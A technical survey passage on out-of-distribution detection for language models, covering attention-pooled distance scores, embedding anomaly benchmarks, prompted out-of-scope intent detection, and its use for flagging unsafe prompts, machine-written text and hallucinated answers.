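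If the columns of Z are a text's token vectors, head j takes the dot product of $w_j$ with every token and turns the results into weights with a softmax. It does the same for $\tilde{Z}$, all the tokens of all the ID training texts together. The distance is

$$d^2(Z) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left( w_j^\top Z\, \mathrm{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w_j) - w_j^\top \tilde{Z}\, \mathrm{softmax}(\beta \tilde{Z}^\top w_j) \right)^2$$

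In the toy example, one head with w = (1, 1) and β = 1 gives the ID tokens, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), dot products of 2 and −2. Their weights are therefore 0.982 and 0.018, and their pooled value is 1.93. The OOD tokens, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both have a dot product of 0, so their pooled value is 0. Measured from the ID text's pooled value, the squared distance is 0 for the ID text and 1.93², or 3.7, for the OOD text. With β = 0, every token gets the same weight, so both pooled values are 0 and the distances are equal.

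Training needs only ID texts. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^2(Z_i) - \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \lVert w_j \rVert^2$$

The first term favors directions in which ID texts differ little, and the second keeps the heads from shrinking to zero. With β = 0 and as many heads as dimensions, a suitable choice of heads makes the distance equal to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Minimizing the loss would not produce that choice, because the loss treats each head separately and, with β = 0, would push all of them toward the single direction in which ID texts vary least. With a larger β, the loss has several minima, at least in the toy example, so different heads may respond to different kinds of token.

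The table shows FAR95 for a summariser (PEGASUS-large) trained on BBC articles and a small Transformer trained to translate English into French. All three methods score the input text's vectors.

| System and OOD texts | Mahalanobis, averaged tokens | One-class network | AP-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summariser, CNN and Daily Mail | 92.2% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
| Summariser, 38 other news publications | 64.0% | 36.1% | 5.8% |
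| Summariser, Reddit posts | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Translator, computing texts | 37.8% | 46.3% | 21.9% |
| Translator, legal texts | 90.8% | 91.5% | 89.2% |
| Translator, 2014 news test set | 98.6% | 98.8% | 95.1% |

The big gains are on news from other publishers, where only the source changes. Averaging had almost completely hidden this change, which can have practical consequences. An earlier study found such a summariser producing "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of CNN articles.

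Translation was much harder for every method, perhaps partly because of the choice of OOD texts, since the 2014 news test set belongs to the same WMT15 collection as the training data. Scores based on the translation model's own uncertainty were about as good as the older distance scores, unlike in summarization. On passages from the Koran, the entropy of the model's output beat AP-OOD applied to the output's vectors, with a FAR95 of 55% against 80%. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a source sentence has few correct translations, so uncertainty in the model's output probably means the text is unfamiliar. Uncertainty is a weaker sign of this in summarization, because an article has many good summaries.

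AP-OOD can also train on auxiliary outliers. It treats exp(−d²), where d is the distance, as the probability that a text is ID. Before weighting, an outlier therefore adds 2.35 to the loss at a squared distance of 0.1, but only 0.05 at a squared distance of 3. Detection of OOD articles improved steadily as the number of outliers grew to 10,000.

Both main systems are far smaller than LLaMA and have a separate encoder. The only generative model of LLaMA's type in the study is Pythia, which has 160 million parameters. Hofmann and colleagues leave larger models to future work. They note that the training data of such models are often secret and so broad that it is unclear what should count as ID, a problem that no pooling method can solve.

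### Embeddings tested without labels

Benchmarks from 2025 pass ready-made text vectors, usually called embeddings, to standard detectors. They test anomaly detection, in which the system gets a collection of normal texts without class labels. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compares 33 embeddings on 12 test sets. The table averages its AUROC figures over the test sets and ten detectors, using the mean of the token vectors for every model except OpenAI's, which returns a single vector.

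| Embedding | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 67.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, adapted by predicting hidden words | 62.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, with supervised contrastive training added | 78.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, adapted by predicting hidden words | 71.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, with supervised contrastive training added | 80.8% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 77.7% |

Despite its larger size, LLaMA-2 did worse than BERT until contrastive training made it place related texts close together, after which it improved on all 12 test sets. The choice of detector mattered less, and deep networks did no better as detectors than nearest neighbours or a one-class support vector machine.

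No method of pooling the tokens was best in every case. For a version of LLaMA-3 with unsupervised contrastive training, averaging the tokens gave 94.8% on one set of Wikipedia topics, while using the end-of-text token gave 75.4%. For the corresponding version of Mistral-7B on abstracts of psychology papers, averaging gave 39.7% and the end-of-text token gave 63.8%.

All the embeddings failed when positive IMDB reviews were treated as normal and negative ones as anomalous, with a best average of 56.5%. Reviews differ in many other ways, such as film, length and style, and these differences obscure the shift from praise to complaint. A developer who wants to detect that shift has to supply sentiment labels.

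*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same divide with eight embeddings, in collections where about 3% of the texts were anomalous. For email spam, the best combination used OpenAI's large embedding and reached an AUROC of 96.4%, but the much smaller MiniLM reached 96.3%. The best results were 64.2% for hate speech and 55.9% for offensive posts. The test for offensive posts contains only 21 of them, too few to distinguish its result from guessing. The paper attributes the low scores to sarcasm and missing context. That is plausible, but in a collection of angry posts, an insult may not stand out even if the embedding captures its meaning perfectly.

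### Whether specialised objectives still help

LLaMA detects text from another task so well that special training objectives can improve almost nothing. These objectives are still useful when a 7-billion-parameter model is too slow or expensive. With VI-OOD, RoBERTa-large, which is about one-twentieth the size, reached a FAR95 of 3.6% on SST-2, compared with 0% for frozen LLaMA-7B.

When new classes come from a familiar source, however, labels still helped LLaMA-7B enormously, although Liu and colleagues trained it only to predict the class name. None of these studies adds a margin loss, a neighbourhood loss or VI-OOD's objective to a large model and then tests it on held-out classes. There is room for improvement, because the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B still accepted 15% of the held-out banking requests. The experiment would need newer models, though, because LLaMA dates from 2023. Its frozen results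 improved with size, so a stronger model might close much of the gap without any special training.

Contrastive training has become part of how general embeddings are made. It added 15 points to LLaMA-2's score in Xiao and Fan's benchmark, which is good evidence that the objective still matters, even if developers of individual classifiers no longer have to apply it themselves.

### Asking the model to reject a request

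The simplest approach is to prompt the model for a label directly, without using vectors. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes a typical prompt, used with Mixtral 8×7B, LLaMA-3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The prompt lists the possible intents, defines an extra out-of-scope label, includes the preceding turns of the conversation and contains an instruction to return one label.

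In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) tested Claude Haiku on intent classification without giving it any training examples. On CLINC150, Haiku scored 88.5% overall, not significantly different from a fine-tuned RoBERTa's 89.1%. It also caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, which they report as an advantage over RoBERTa. On ATIS, a dataset of flight requests whose intents overlap more, Haiku scored 84.1% and RoBERTa scored 95.9%.

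The advantage in rejecting requests may depend on how RoBERTa was scored. Podolskiy and colleagues used a Mahalanobis score with RoBERTa and caught 92.7% of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests while accepting 95% of the supported ones. A prompted label also has no adjustable threshold, so a bank that finds Haiku too strict or too lenient can only reword the prompt. But a bank that introduces a new service can just add it to the list. When Rodrigues and Vas tested both models on another app with different intents, the fine-tuned classifier scored 0% and the prompted model about 94%.

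Prompting may also leave information in a model's internal representations unused. *ELOQ* (2024) tested whether language models can detect when a document doesn't contain the answer to a question. Classifiers trained on these representations consistently did better than asking the models directly.

### Unsafe prompts, machine-written text and wrong answers

Some researchers now treat safety as OOD detection. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (*Trust the Typical*, February 2026) collected about 40,000 harmless prompts and built a system that flags text that differs from them. Three embedding models each turn the text into a vector. For each model, the system computes four numbers that describe whether the text lies among the harmless prompts and whether those prompts lie near it. It then fits a density model or a one-class boundary to all 12 numbers.

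The table compares the one-class version, called T3, with DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples. False alarms are the share of safe prompts that a system flags when it catches 95% of harmful texts.

| Harmful texts | T3, AUROC | T3, false alarms | DuoGuard, AUROC | DuoGuard, false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OffensEval | 99.4% | 2.0% | 82.7% | 75.2% |
| AdvBench | 95.8% | 17.3% | 82.4% | 93.3% |
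| HarmBench | 81.0% | 58.5% | 80.1% | 95.5% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 80.6% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 87.6% | 84.2% | 78.1% |

The first row is in effect a cross-task test, because OffensEval consists of tweets and the safe texts are instructions to an assistant. A detector could score well by recognising tweets, whether or not they are offensive. Results fall sharply on BeaverTails and XSTest, where harmful requests look more like ordinary ones. A dangerous question in plain English need not deviate from typical language, though Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks must. Two of the four numbers depend on the other texts in the test batch, so a prompt that arrives alone might get a different score.

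Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, detect machine-written text by treating it as ID and human writing as OOD, which reverses the usual roles. They do this because people write in too many ways to form one class. Their method had an AUROC of 98.3% and a FAR95 of 8.9% on the DeepFake dataset with a RoBERTa encoder. Among deliberately disguised texts, two human texts were farther apart on average (0.87) than a human and a machine text (0.79). A ball around the compact machine class can separate such texts better than a straight boundary between two classes.

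Hallucination detection, finally, looks for false statements in a model's output. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, also from February, regard each new token as a classification with the whole vocabulary as classes. One of their two scores measures how far the representation z is from the point where the model would prefer another token c to its first choice ĉ:

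$$D(z,c) = \frac{\lvert (w_{\hat c} - w_c)^\top z + b_{\hat c} - b_c \rvert}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert}$$

They divide this by the length of z, measured from an estimated centre of the training data, and average the result over likely alternatives and over all the tokens in the answer. Small distances suggest a wrong answer. With Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers to school mathematics problems was 76.4%, compared with 69.6% for perplexity. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 77.2% and 71.5%.

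The method uses formulas from OOD detection, but its goal is selective prediction. A school mathematics problem is in-distribution for these models, so the detector should flag it only if the model's answer is wrong. The detector would miss a wrong answer given with high confidence, far from any decision boundary. The method's advantage over simpler scores can also shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as in the trivia dataset TriviaQA.
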